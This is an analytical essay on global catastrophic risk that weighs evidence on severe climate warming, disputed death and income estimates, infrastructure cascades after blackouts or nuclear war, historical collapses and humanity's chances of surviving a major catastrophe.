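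Low clouds over the subtropical oceans are a possible exception. Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019) simulated a small patch of them and found that they broke up when CO2 rose above about 1,200 ppm. Losing these clouds would warm the world by roughly another 8 °C. The result comes from one simplified model. The SSP5-8.5 scenario came close to that concentration by 2100, but the High scenario would stay hundreds of ppm below it, so the danger now seems remote unless emissions remain high well into the next century.

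The risk also depends on how long the world stays above a threshold. IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose scientists helped write UNEP's September report, notes that larger and longer warming above 1.5 °C makes irreversible change more likely. Ice sheets react slowly, so they might survive a few decades above their thresholds, but faster systems might not. Richard Betts, a co-author of the same report, expects the world to stay above 1.5 °C for "many, many decades" (Borenstein, 2026).

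### Weitzman's argument and Nordhaus's reply

Weitzman argued in 2009 that the small chance of extreme warming could outweigh everything else in an economic assessment of climate policy. He reasoned that when people know little about how uncertain a quantity is, the probabilities they give it should have a fat tail, and that each further loss hurts people more as they become poorer.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that warming costs 2% of the world's income and a 1% chance that it costs 90%. Measured in money, the unlikely case makes up about 31% of the average loss. Economists often assume that the loss of welfare is 1/c − 1, where c is the share of income that remains. On that assumption, the unlikely case makes up about 82% of the average welfare loss.

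Still worse cases might each leave half as much income as the one before, which is about twice as bad for welfare. If each is also half as likely as the one before, every case adds about the same amount to the average loss, which grows without limit as more cases are included. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it implies that society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

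William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for bringing climate change into economic models, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions. It requires welfare to fall without limit as income approaches zero, yet people accept small risks of death for modest benefits every day. The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on asteroids and many other remote dangers. When Nordhaus tested extreme cases in an economic model, a catastrophe required high climate sensitivity, severe damage and a failure of policy together, since a government that saw the danger could cut emissions in time.

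Nordhaus is right that an infinite loss cannot guide policy. But Weitzman's more modest point still holds, as he argued in a later reply. The policy conclusion depends heavily on how quickly the probabilities fall as outcomes become more extreme, and there is little data on that.

Evidence since then has made the highest climate sensitivities look less likely. Weitzman took from 22 earlier studies a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7 °C, but the IPCC's 2021 range implies a 5% chance that it exceeds about 5 °C. Estimates for somewhat lower sensitivities have changed much less. Wagner and Weitzman (2015), in *Climate Shock*, estimated an 11% chance that greenhouse gases equivalent to 700 ppm of carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 6 °C of warming. That requires a sensitivity above about 4.5 °C, and the IPCC's range still allows a nearly 10% chance of this. Roe and Bauman (2013)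 point out that the highest sensitivities also take the longest to produce their full warming, often many centuries, so people would have time to react.

In one of the new scenarios, emissions follow roughly the High path until mid-century and then fall to net zero by 2100. Hausfather's median for 2100 is 2.8 °C, with a range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C, so changing course at mid-century lowers the median and the upper end by only about half a degree. The larger benefit comes after 2100, when warming continues in the High scenario. Cooling the planet again would require removing carbon dioxide on an enormous scale. In the scenario that relies on this most, people remove 2.4 trillion tonnes by 2150, about 60 years of today's emissions, largely with technologies still at an early stage.

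## What severe warming would do to societies

Warming of 3 °C or more would harm people through heat, failed harvests, water shortage, rising seas, displacement and perhaps war. Researchers have estimated how many people would face most of these dangers at a given temperature, but have done much less work on how many would die. The most widely shared death toll, 4 billion at 3 °C, was not an estimate.

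### Heat

People shed heat mainly by sweating, which cools the skin only if the sweat evaporates. Heat and humidity are therefore combined in the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade would overheat and die within hours. Sherwood and Huber, who proposed this limit in 2010, calculated that some regions would begin to pass it after about 7 °C of global warming, and most places where people now live would pass it at 11 or 12 °C. Later experiments with young volunteers found that the body starts to overheat several degrees below the limit, so parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf could have deadly days much sooner.

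Kemp and colleagues used a cruder measure, an average annual temperature above 29 °C. Today 0.8% of land is that hot, and about 30 million people live there. With 2.8 °C of warming around 2070 and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live in such heat. They also cite an IPCC finding that 50 to 75% of humanity could face life-threatening heat and humidity by 2100. But Mora and colleagues (2017) found that about 30% of people already face such conditions on at least 20 days a year, and most of them survive because they can rest, drink and find shade or cooling. These protections can fail together, for example when a cyclone cuts off electricity just before a heatwave.

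### Harvests and water

Trade normally makes up for a bad harvest in one country, so the danger is greatest when several exporters have bad harvests in the same year. Kemp and colleagues cite a 7% annual chance that the four leading maize exporters would all lose more than 10% of their crop at 2 °C of warming, and an 86% chance at 4 °C. The calculation assumes that farmers keep planting the same varieties in the same places.

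Hultgren and colleagues (2025) allowed for adaptation by studying how farmers in more than 12,000 regions have coped with different climates. They estimated that each degree of global warming lowers production of the main crops by about 120 kcal per person per day. At 3 °C the loss would be about 360 kcal, or 13% of the recommended diet. Food prices would rise, and more people in poor countries would go hungry. But farmers grow far more calories than people eat, and the loss would build up over decades, during which yields may rise for other reasons. In models of the worst famines after a nuclear war, much larger losses occur within two years.

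The IPCC's 2022 report estimated that droughts would leave 0.8 to 3 billion people chronically short of water at 2 °C of warming, and up to about 4 billion at 4 °C. Farming takes about 70% of the water people withdraw, so they would feel most of the shortage through lost irrigation and higher food prices. Many of them would therefore also be among those harmed by poor harvests, and adding the two totals would count them twice.

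### Rising seas and displacement

If warming reaches 3 °C by 2100, the IPCC expects sea level to be about 0.6 m higher than it was around 2000 (likely range 0.5 to 0.8 m). A rise of 0.75 m would double the number of people exposed to a once-in-a-century coastal flood, even if the population stayed the same. Rich cities can build defences against a rise of that size, but many farming deltas and small islands cannot.

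The World Bank estimated in 2021 that 44 to 216 million people in six developing regions would move within their own countries by 2050 because of failing crops, water shortages and rising seas. The higher figure is based on unequal development and high emissions, which would bring a little over 2 °C of warming by then. It is under 3% of humanity, but about twice the number of people now displaced by war and persecution. Many people would escape the worst effects by moving, so a large number of migrants does not imply a large number of deaths.

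### Does warming cause wars?

A drought can make violence more likely by ruining farmers, who then have less to lose by joining an armed group, and by reducing the tax revenue that pays for police and relief. It can also make fighting harder, because armies need food and water. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) pooled 60 studies and found that an unusually hot or wet period (one standard deviation from the local norm) raised the frequency of conflict between groups by about 14%. Buhaug and colleagues (2014) objected that the studies were too different to combine and that the selection favoured positive results. Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed to another bias, that researchers mostly study places already known for conflict.

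Mach and colleagues (2019) asked eleven experts from opposing sides of this dispute. They agreed that climate had influenced armed conflict within countries, and their best estimates attributed 3 to 20% of the risk over the past century to it. They ranked poverty, weak governments and inequality between groups well above climate as causes. They put the chance that climate would substantially raise the risk at 13% with 2 °C of warming and 26% with 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues are also cautious, calling climate change "possibly" a risk factor, especially where ethnic conflict already exists.

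The evidence that warming increases violence is therefore moderate for local conflicts and very thin for wars between states. Civil wars alone would not bring a global catastrophe, since even a 50% rise in recent battle deaths would add perhaps 100,000 a year. A war between nuclear powers under stress is the larger worry. India and Pakistan share the Indus river, and in April 2025 India suspended the treaty that divides its water. It did so after a militant attack, not a drought, but the suspension made water part of the dispute. Nobody has measured how much warming changes the chance of nuclear war, but even a small effect would matter. If warming raised the annual chance from 0.25% to 0.3%, the chance over a century would rise from 22% to 26%.

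### Projected deaths

The WHO expects about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. Bressler (2021) estimates that changing temperatures alone would cause 83 million deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1 °C, compared with 9 million if it stops at 2.4 °C. Under the lowest assumptions, extra emissions would save lives because winters would be milder, while under the highest they would cause three times as many deaths as in the central estimate.

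Carleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that under very high emissions, the yearly death rate in 2100 would be 221 per 100,000 higher if people stayed as poor and unprepared as they are now, but 73 per 100,000 higher after allowing for rising incomes and adaptation. In a population of 10 billion, the lower figure is about 7 million extra deaths a year, roughly a ninth of the number who now die each year from all causes. At that rate it would take more than a century to reach 830 million deaths, the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, and more than 10 billion people would die of other causes in that time.

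These estimates mostly leave out famine, war and the failure of governments. Kemp and colleagues report that only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health (9%) discussed such extreme or systemic effects. The true toll could be much higher, but no one has published a calculation of how 3 or 4 °C of warming could lead to billions of deaths.

### Income losses and a retracted paper

Economists disagree even more about how warming would affect income than epidemiologists do about how many deaths it would cause. In the press briefing *Die Kosten des Klimawandels*, Auffhammer, Schwarze and Seneviratne (2026) discussed two estimates for 3 °C of warming that differ more than fifteenfold. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, cite a range that falls between the two.

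| Estimate | Warming | World output compared with no further warming |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) | 3 °C | about 3% lower |
| Range cited by Burgess and colleagues | 2.1–3.5 °C by 2100 | 2–15% lower |
| Bilal and Känzig (2026) | 3 °C | about 50% lower |
| Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), retracted | very high emissions to 2100 | 62% lower |

Part of the gap comes from which temperature researchers use. Most economists compare a country's output with its own weather. Bilal and Känzig compared output with global temperature, which also tracks storms, droughts and floods elsewhere. This captures more of the damage, but there is only one global temperature record, so the estimate rests on a few unusually warm or cool years.

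Economists also disagree on whether a hot year lowers output once or slows growth permanently. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper from November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner found that the usual method, which ignores the seasons, understates the loss of growth at mid-century by 0.05 percentage points a year, about 16% of its estimate. Correcting for this brings the loss to roughly 0.4 points a year. If that lasted 75 years, the world would be about a quarter poorer than it would otherwise have been.

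"Poorer" here means poorer than the world would have been without the warming. At 2% growth a year, the world economy would be 4.4 times its present size after 75 years, and still 2.2 times if warming halved it. At 1% growth, the same loss would leave it about the size it is now. A 50% loss could mean slower growth or almost none, depending on an underlying growth rate that no one can forecast, and a world average would hide countries that became much poorer.

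The most influential of the high estimates no longer stands. In *Nature* in April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research calculated that the world was already committed to a 19% loss of income by about 2050. In August 2025 critics showed that anomalies in the data for one country, Uzbekistan, had inflated the results. Without those anomalies, the projected loss by 2100 fell from 62% to about a third of that, close to earlier estimates. Christof Schötz also argued that the paper understated its uncertainty and that correcting this left the results statistically insignificant.

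The journal judged the corrections too large for an erratum, and Kotz and his co-authors withdrew the paper on 3 December 2025. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they would submit a revised version for peer review, but no peer-reviewed replacement appears to have been published. Their revised estimate is a 17% loss by mid-century with a wider margin of error, but Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignores strong correlations between regions in the same economic zone. Before the retraction, a network of central banks had built the paper into the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate change, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* describes. The 19% and 62% figures should no longer be used as evidence, though the retraction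 does not affect Bilal and Känzig's separate estimate.

### The dispute over the worst case

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argued that climate change could plausibly lead to worldwide collapse, even at modest levels of warming, and that too few researchers study how. They gave four reasons for concern. Climate change contributed to past collapses and mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. It could also hamper recovery from another disaster. Finally, many smaller stresses could combine until whole systems fail, as in the 2008 financial crisis. They proposed a special IPCC report on the subject.

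Burgess and colleagues agreed that extreme scenarios deserve study but denied that researchers neglect them. The hottest emissions scenarios, which they called implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts. They argued that income per person would more than double in most countries by 2100 even under pessimistic assumptions. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can do harm, and cited the forced sterilisations that followed predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s and a survey in which 45% of young people said thoughts about climate change affected their daily lives.

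Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that a hot scenario is not the same as a catastrophic one. Most studies of high emissions calculate direct effects, such as lost crops, but not how governments or neighbours would respond. Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022), largely agreed, saying that studies of high emissions were more common than Kemp and colleagues acknowledged but rarely covered these knock-on effects. Counting how often scenarios are mentioned does not address this point. Burgess and colleagues have turned out to be largely right about emissions, since climate modellers have now dropped the hottest scenario, although the modellers' new highest scenario still leaves a chance of passing 4 °C by 2100.

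The reply also included a calculation in which catastrophe could arise at any of five layers: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding it, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. This figure is best read as an illustration of how small chances add up. The 99% is an assumption, and the calculation treats a failure in any one layer as enough, which is doubtful because high emissions harm nobody unless the climate responds and societies cannot cope. If catastrophe needed failures in at least two layers, its chance on the same numbers would be about 0.1%. Kemp and colleagues point out that the layers are not independent, which would raise that figure.

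Baum argues that the case for counting climate change among global catastrophic risks is no more speculative than the case for nuclear winter, since both depend on uncertain chains of events. The comparison is fair for the physical steps. But modellers have estimated how many people a nuclear winter would leave without food, whereas their work on climate change stops at the point where societies begin to respond, and most of the danger would lie in that response.

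### What the actuaries' report rests on

The figure of 4 billion deaths comes from Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*, a report by British actuaries and climate scientists at the University of Exeter. They proposed managing climate risk the way insurers manage the risk of bankruptcy. A table in an appendix sorts harm into five levels of severity. The "catastrophic" row lists warming of 2 °C or more by 2050, more than 2 billion deaths and an economic loss of at least 25%. The "extreme" row lists 3 °C or more by 2050, more than 4 billion deaths and a loss of at least 50%.

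Newspapers and campaigners read the rows as predictions. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, helped start a campaign called "4 Billion Dead". climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), by the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay, pointed out that the table is labelled "illustrative" and "not a prediction". One of the report's authors confirmed to him that the death figures were not based on scientific analysis. The web page for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Planetary Solvency* now explains that each column is a separate scale, much as a hospital might class a very high fever and a failing organ as critical without implying that one causes the other.

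Trust and colleagues had declined to assess mortality because so little research existed. The thresholds seem to come from *Climate Endgame*, in which Kemp and colleagues used population losses of 10% and 25% as dividing lines. *4BD Launch Event*, a mailing-list message by Spratt (2026), quotes an unnamed person close to the report who gives the same origin. This is hearsay, but the arithmetic fits, since a quarter of 8 billion people is 2 billion. The thresholds defined how bad an event must be to earn a label, but they were treated in public as a forecast that the event would happen.

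The team's own publicity made the misreading easier. The University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown* pairs 2 °C by 2050 with "a possible 25% loss" of world output, and both figures come from the same row. The "extreme" row's 3 °C by 2050 is also implausible, because getting there from today's 1.4 °C would take about 0.7 °C of warming a decade, more than twice the current rate that Trust and colleagues report.

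Their economic figures are weak as well. The forecast of a 50% loss between 2070 and 2090 comes from an earlier report that used a reverse stress test, which starts from failure and works back to what could cause it. Such a test can show that failure is conceivable but not how likely it is. The 19% loss by 2050 comes from the paper that Kotz and his co-authors later retracted. Trust and colleagues' criticism of the low estimates is better supported. Those estimates leave out tipping points, migration and conflict, and one assumes that warming would barely affect 87% of the economy. These flaws are a good reason to think a loss of 2 or 3% is too low, but they don't justify choosing 50%.

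### Slow damage that lasts

Warming takes decades, so farmers have time to change crops, cities to build sea walls and people to move. Buildings, roads and power stations wear out anyway, so a society that adapts gradually can put their replacements in better places at little extra cost. If the climate changes faster than these structures wear out, owners have to abandon them early. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) separates the cost of adjusting to a new climate, such as relocating a port, from costs that last as long as that climate does, such as extra cooling. Slower change reduces the adjustment costs but not the lasting ones.

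Because warming is slow, each year is only a little worse than the last, which also weakens the motive to act. Trust and colleagues describe another trap they call derailment, in which countries spend so much on coping with disasters that they can no longer afford to cut emissions.

Some changes would be fast. Trust and colleagues report that if the Atlantic circulation collapsed on top of 2.5 °C of warming, more than half of the land suitable for wheat and maize could be lost, and the change might take only decades. Attempts to cool the planet could also be dangerous. If governments sprayed reflective particles into the stratosphere and a war or an economic collapse then stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would return within years, when the world was less able to cope.

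The damage would also last far longer than a nuclear winter, which would mostly fade within a decade or so. Carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm for many centuries unless people remove it. The IPCC estimates that the sea would rise by 2 to 6 m over 2,000 years if warming peaked at 2 °C, and by 19 to 22 m if it peaked at 5 °C. In simulations that Kemp and colleagues cite, the West Antarctic ice sheet does not regain its present size after passing its tipping point, even if temperatures return to today's level.

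## When mass death turns into collapse

Nobody knows how many people a modern country can lose before its government, industry and trade fail. The National Academies concluded that researchers cannot yet identify the point at which failures in several systems add up to social breakdown.

The death toll alone is a poor predictor of whether a society will collapse. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, yet its government and war industry kept working. In 1991 it broke up with few deaths, and Russia's output fell by about 40% over the following years. Whether a society survives depends largely on which people and equipment it loses, how quickly, and whether anyone outside can help.

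### What stops when the power fails

Almost every service in an industrial country needs electricity, so a long power cut shows how one failure leads to others. *What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), written for the German parliament, traces the effects of an outage covering several federal states for at least two weeks.

| Time without power | What has stopped or is running out |
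|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Landline phones, electric trains, most petrol pumps, cash machines, port cranes, tap water in high-lying districts |
| 1 day | Most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies; fuel for the generators that keep livestock alive |
| 2 to 3 days | Backup power at most food warehouses and for the federal government's own networks |
| A few days | Food in the shops; many bank branches |
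| 1 week | Hospital care, with shortages of insulin, blood products and dialysis fluid |

Many of these services need one another to restart. Hospitals and waterworks can run on generators, but generators need diesel, tankers need clear roads, and dispatchers need working phones. Germany's fuel reserves could cover a long outage, and workers could fill tankers by gravity. Petermann and colleagues still expected many places to run short of fuel, because blocked roads and dead phone lines would make deliveries hard to organise.

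When the power goes out, the water supply fails because electric pumps lift water from the ground and push it through the pipes. Toilets then stop flushing, sewage can overflow, and firefighters run short of water just as people start cooking and lighting their homes without electricity. Germany had 5,200 emergency wells, about one for every 16,000 people. Banks could still settle payments with one another, but customers could not reach their banks, so people with money in their accounts might be unable to buy food.

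Fertiliser and medicine run out more slowly. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, so losing gas or power reduces later harvests, as Moersdorf and colleagues found in *The fragile state of industrial agriculture*. Medicines depend on trade as well as power. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites research on how New Zealand, though far from any likely target, could lose access to medicines if trade collapsed after a nuclear war.

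Petermann and colleagues thought it would be almost impossible to prevent society from collapsing in such an outage. They were describing a breakdown of services over a few weeks, not a lasting collapse, and unaffected regions could still send help. They also doubted the common assumption that people would panic or turn on one another. They expected some people to become aggressive and others to cooperate, and found too little research to say which would be more common.

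### Estimates of lost industry, food and water

A nuclear war would do more lasting damage than a power cut. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, estimated the area each warhead would destroy and used a public map to count the industrial sites inside it. They then used a curve fitted to seven past disruptions to account for surviving factories that would lose their suppliers.

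If India and Pakistan each hit the other's cities with 85 warheads of 15 kilotons, India would lose about 5% of its industrial output and Pakistan about 22%. If Russia hit the United States with 2,030 warheads of 100 to 800 kilotons and suffered similar damage itself, each country would lose about 58% of its output, and world output would fall by at least 20%.

The 58% figure assumes an extreme attack, with more warheads than Russia now deploys. The 20% figure, however, leaves out financial panic, attacks on other NATO countries and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, which could damage power grids across much of a continent. The United States and Russia produce roughly a fifth of the world's industrial output, so their own losses would lower the world total by about 12%. The other 8 points or more would come from disrupted trade with countries that were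 not attacked.

The length of a power cut matters as much as its extent. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how food supplies depend on the power grid, fuel, the internet, transport and workers. If a cyberattack disabled the American grid for weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if food were shared fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse cut power to most of the continental United States and repairs took a year, famine could follow. The paper checks the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, a weak test for a year without power in a much larger economy.

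Nuclear winter could also cut off water in cities that the war had spared. *Frost depth increase under a nuclear winter scenario* (Lamilla Cuellar, Palm and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much deeper the ground would freeze after a war between the United States and Russia that cooled the planet by up to 10 °C. It estimates that 5 to 9 million km of urban water pipes in 92 countries would be at risk, and that more than 2 billion people might lose their main source of water. These figures assume the most severe smoke scenario and rely on pipe locations inferred partly from night-time lights.

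Texas experienced this on a small scale in February 2021. After winter storms and power cuts, more than 1,200 public water systems had problems, and about a third of residents had no water or had to boil it, according to ASIS International's *Winter Storms Continue to Stress Aging U.S. Infrastructure*. Cities could protect many of their pipes by piling soil over them. Williams, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Protection of subterranean water infrastructure in an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* that this could reduce the number of people affected by up to about 90%. It would take a great deal of labour and machinery, much of it before the first hard winter.

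Other calculations are more hopeful. Cole et al. (2016), in *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, concluded that methods that need no industry could feed the world several times over. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, thought that nearly everyone could also have water, shelter, medicine and transport in the short and medium term. These studies show what is physically possible, but frightened governments without phones would achieve far less. Denkenberger co-wrote most of the research on industry, food and pipes described here, both alarming and hopeful, so it needs independent checks as much as the work on resilient foods does. Even so, the German fuel reserves support Jehn's conclusion in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that cooperation and coordination are likely to run short before physical resources do.

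### Buildings, workers and land

A nuclear war would destroy factories, refineries and ports and kill the people who run them, but mainly in the countries that were fighting. Other countries would keep their equipment and staff, but would have to cope with lost trade and perhaps several years of failed harvests. They could supply parts and fuel for rebuilding if they could still feed their own people.

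A pandemic would leave power stations intact but reduce the workforce at all of them, in most countries at about the same time. More workers would be absent than had died, because people also stay at home when they are ill, afraid or caring for others. Venezuela shows how equipment fails without staff. By the time of the 2019 blackout, almost half of the state power company's skilled employees had left the country, according to a union official cited in *Blackouts in Venezuela* (Viscidi and Graham, 2021). Crews had stopped clearing brush from under the power lines about three years before the blackout.

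Caracas Chronicles' *The Price Tag of the Blackout* (2019) reports that Venezuela's blackout cut oil production from 1.1 million barrels a day to about 0.5 million and permanently ruined 73 of the cells used to make aluminium. Chatham House puts the generating capacity available in 2019 at less than a third of installed capacity, and the authorities in 20 states rationed power. Years of low pay and bad management had contributed to the failures, so losing half the staff to an epidemic might do less damage where the equipment was in good repair. But Venezuela could still buy parts and expertise abroad, which might be impossible if every country were short of engineers.

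When essential work depends on small teams, the number of teams unable to operate can rise faster than the number of deaths. Suppose a control room has five qualified operators and needs at least four. If a disease kills 10% of people at random, the chance that the room loses too many operators to run is about 8%. If it kills 30%, the chance is about 47%. Three times as many deaths would therefore disable almost six times as many control rooms. Other sites could probably lend staff if 8% of rooms were disabled, but few would have anyone to spare if 47% were.

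Warming destroys much less at once than a nuclear war would. It lowers harvests and floods land over decades, while people keep repairing and replacing what they use. Pakistan's floods of 2022 covered 4 million hectares of farmland, damaged more than 2 million homes and displaced 6.4 million people, but the state survived, and foreign donors promised more than $1.7 billion. Collapse would be more likely if each disaster struck before people had repaired the damage from the last, or if a war or an epidemic hit a country that warming had already impoverished. The National Academies warn that economic models of climate change assume gradual adjustment, so a model in which societies cope well with warming is weak evidence of how they would cope with a war.

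### What past collapses show

The largest known case of mass death followed by collapse took place in the Americas. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 regional estimates and put the population before 1492 at 60.5 million, with a middle range of 45 to 78 million. They estimated that it fell by about 90% over the next century, to some 6 million. The loss was more than a tenth of humanity at the time. The starting figure is uncertain because estimates for Mexico alone run from under 3 million to over 52 million, and the first full Spanish census there came almost fifty years after the invasion.

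Researchers disagree about how much of the loss was due to disease. According to *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, most think the epidemics killed so many because people had no inherited resistance to European diseases. Others give as much weight to war, killings, ruined infrastructure and falling birth rates, which would also have made the epidemics worse.

Events in Mexico suggest that disease and conquest reinforced each other. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* reports that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people there within six months. That was a fifth to a third of the population, assuming a high starting figure of 25 million. The dead included the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac, while the Spaniards were immune. The Aztecs still fought on until the Spaniards and their local allies took the capital in 1521. Over the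 following decades, new epidemics struck people whose conquerors controlled their land and labour. The Americas therefore provide stronger evidence that disease and invasion together can end a society than that a pandemic alone would.

In western Europe the Roman state failed first, and much of the population loss came later. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people at its height to some tens of thousands by the late sixth century, partly because the empire lost North Africa, which had supplied much of the city's grain. Many people moved away. Jehn (2025), in *The people's history of collapse*, a summary of Luke Kemp's book on societal collapse, says that political collapse often took years or decades and economic breakdown up to a century, while populations changed over several centuries. The kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean depended on one another for food and for the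 tin they needed to make bronze. Around 1200 BC, raids, a shift in climate and poor harvests broke those links, and most of the kingdoms fell.

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) analyses 324 fallen regimes and empires, and argues mainly that inequality and corruption weaken a state until a drought, a war or an epidemic topples it. Research at Washington State University found that states' risk of ending rose steeply over their first two centuries, which also supports the idea that states become fragile. By this reasoning, the same death toll could destroy one country but not another.

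Kemp also argues that many ordinary people were better off after a collapse, pointing to skeletons which show that people grew taller once rulers stopped taking their food. This is doubtful for Rome. A reader replying to Jehn cited a historian of Rome who finds that most other signs of living standards got worse, and who thinks disease in crowded cities made people shorter under the empire. Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to help anyone, partly because states now have nuclear weapons and people can no longer easily return to growing their own food. About a quarter of the world's workers work in farming, but only around 3% do in rich countries.

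### Societies that absorbed huge losses

Europe lost about half its people to the Black Death, but most of its kingdoms and cities survived. Egypt, which may have lost a third or more, is a more disputed case. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, describe how its Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments instead of relief during plague and floods, and how civil war, the murder of the sultan and the collapse of the empire followed. But the Mamluk state lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, some 170 years after the plague arrived. Egypt is therefore better evidence that a badly governed state can survive an enormous loss.

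Hoyer and colleagues studied more than 150 past crises and found that most ended in mass death, failed institutions, civil war or collapse. Because they studied only societies already in crisis, this does not show that most mass deaths lead to collapse. They also describe cases in which reform averted disaster, such as Britain in the mid-19th century and the United States in the early 20th, but these involved poverty and unrest, so they don't show what happens when a large part of the population dies.

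The Soviet Union lost about one in seven of its people in the Second World War, probably the highest share for any industrial state that kept functioning, and it received food, vehicles and raw materials from the United States and Britain. If every country lost 10% of its people, each would lose a smaller share than the Soviet Union did, but without the same prospect of outside help. A loss of 25% or 50% would be far greater than the Soviet one. Medieval farmers who survived the plague could still feed themselves, but survivors in a modern city would need power, fuel and transport systems to keep working.

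### Connections that spread damage and bring help

Global trade can spread the effects of a local disaster far beyond where it happens. Factories often hold less than a month's supply of critical parts, and when floods hit Thailand in 2011, a shortage of hard drives and other components closed factories on several continents. Kemp worries that although the world economy handles small shocks well, a large enough one could spread from network to network and bring down the whole system.

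The same connections also let unharmed countries help. Jehn notes that when modern states fail, they usually have a new government within a few years, partly because other countries have an interest in stabilising them. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed more than 200,000 people, about 2% of the population, and wrecked hospitals and government buildings. Foreign aid replaced some of what was lost, but United Nations peacekeepers also brought in cholera, which killed a further 10,000 people.

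How much help arrives depends on how much of the world is undamaged. After a war between India and Pakistan that produced little smoke, almost all the world's industry would still be running. After the largest war that Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger modelled, world industrial output would fall by at least 20%. If output had been growing by 2% a year, a 20% fall would return it to its level about eleven years earlier, when the world was functioning normally. The greater danger would be losing goods that come from only a few places, such as power transformers or the ingredients of medicines, while harvests were also failing.

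In a severe pandemic, most countries would need the same help at the same time, as they did with vaccines and protective equipment during COVID-19. Closing borders could protect a country the disease had not reached, but it would also cut off the supplies its hospitals and power stations depended on.

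## What recovery from a large setback would look like

Recovery can begin only if enough people live through the catastrophe and any collapse that follows. Survival also matters for its own sake. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the death of even 99% of humanity, because it would leave no later generations.

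### Survival after the death of most people

Luisa Rodriguez's article *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* gives the most detailed public argument that people would survive a collapse. Rodriguez examined three catastrophes, assuming that after each one power, water, industrial farming and government failed almost everywhere for more than six months, and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

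| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Expected number alive after the worst years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | 10 to 100 million | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | Tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

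Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and extinction would require every one of them to fail. If there are n groups, each has the same chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

chance of extinction = q^n

Suppose the 800,000 survivors of the worst case live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all 80 die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. It rises to 45% if each group has a 99% chance of dying out, but Rodriguez considers that assumption too pessimistic.

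The weak point is the assumption that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Groups on different continents would not face the same drought or poisoned well, but they might all face a cold climate or a pathogen that persists in animals. If there were a 5% chance of a shock that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that any such link makes her figures too low. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not at some point between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without further damage to the environment.

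Radiation would probably not reach everyone. A 1983 study estimated that a war using 10,000 megatons would leave deadly fallout on about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez puts today's American and Russian arsenals at roughly 2,500 megatons, and scaling the estimate down in proportion gives 7.5%. Some of the world's 440 or so nuclear power reactors might also melt down if nobody maintained their cooling systems, but few are in the Southern Hemisphere, and Australia's only reactor is a small one used for research.

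### How few people would be enough

Rodriguez puts the smallest viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Below that, inbreeding makes inherited disease more common but does not make extinction certain. Some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population grew rapidly.

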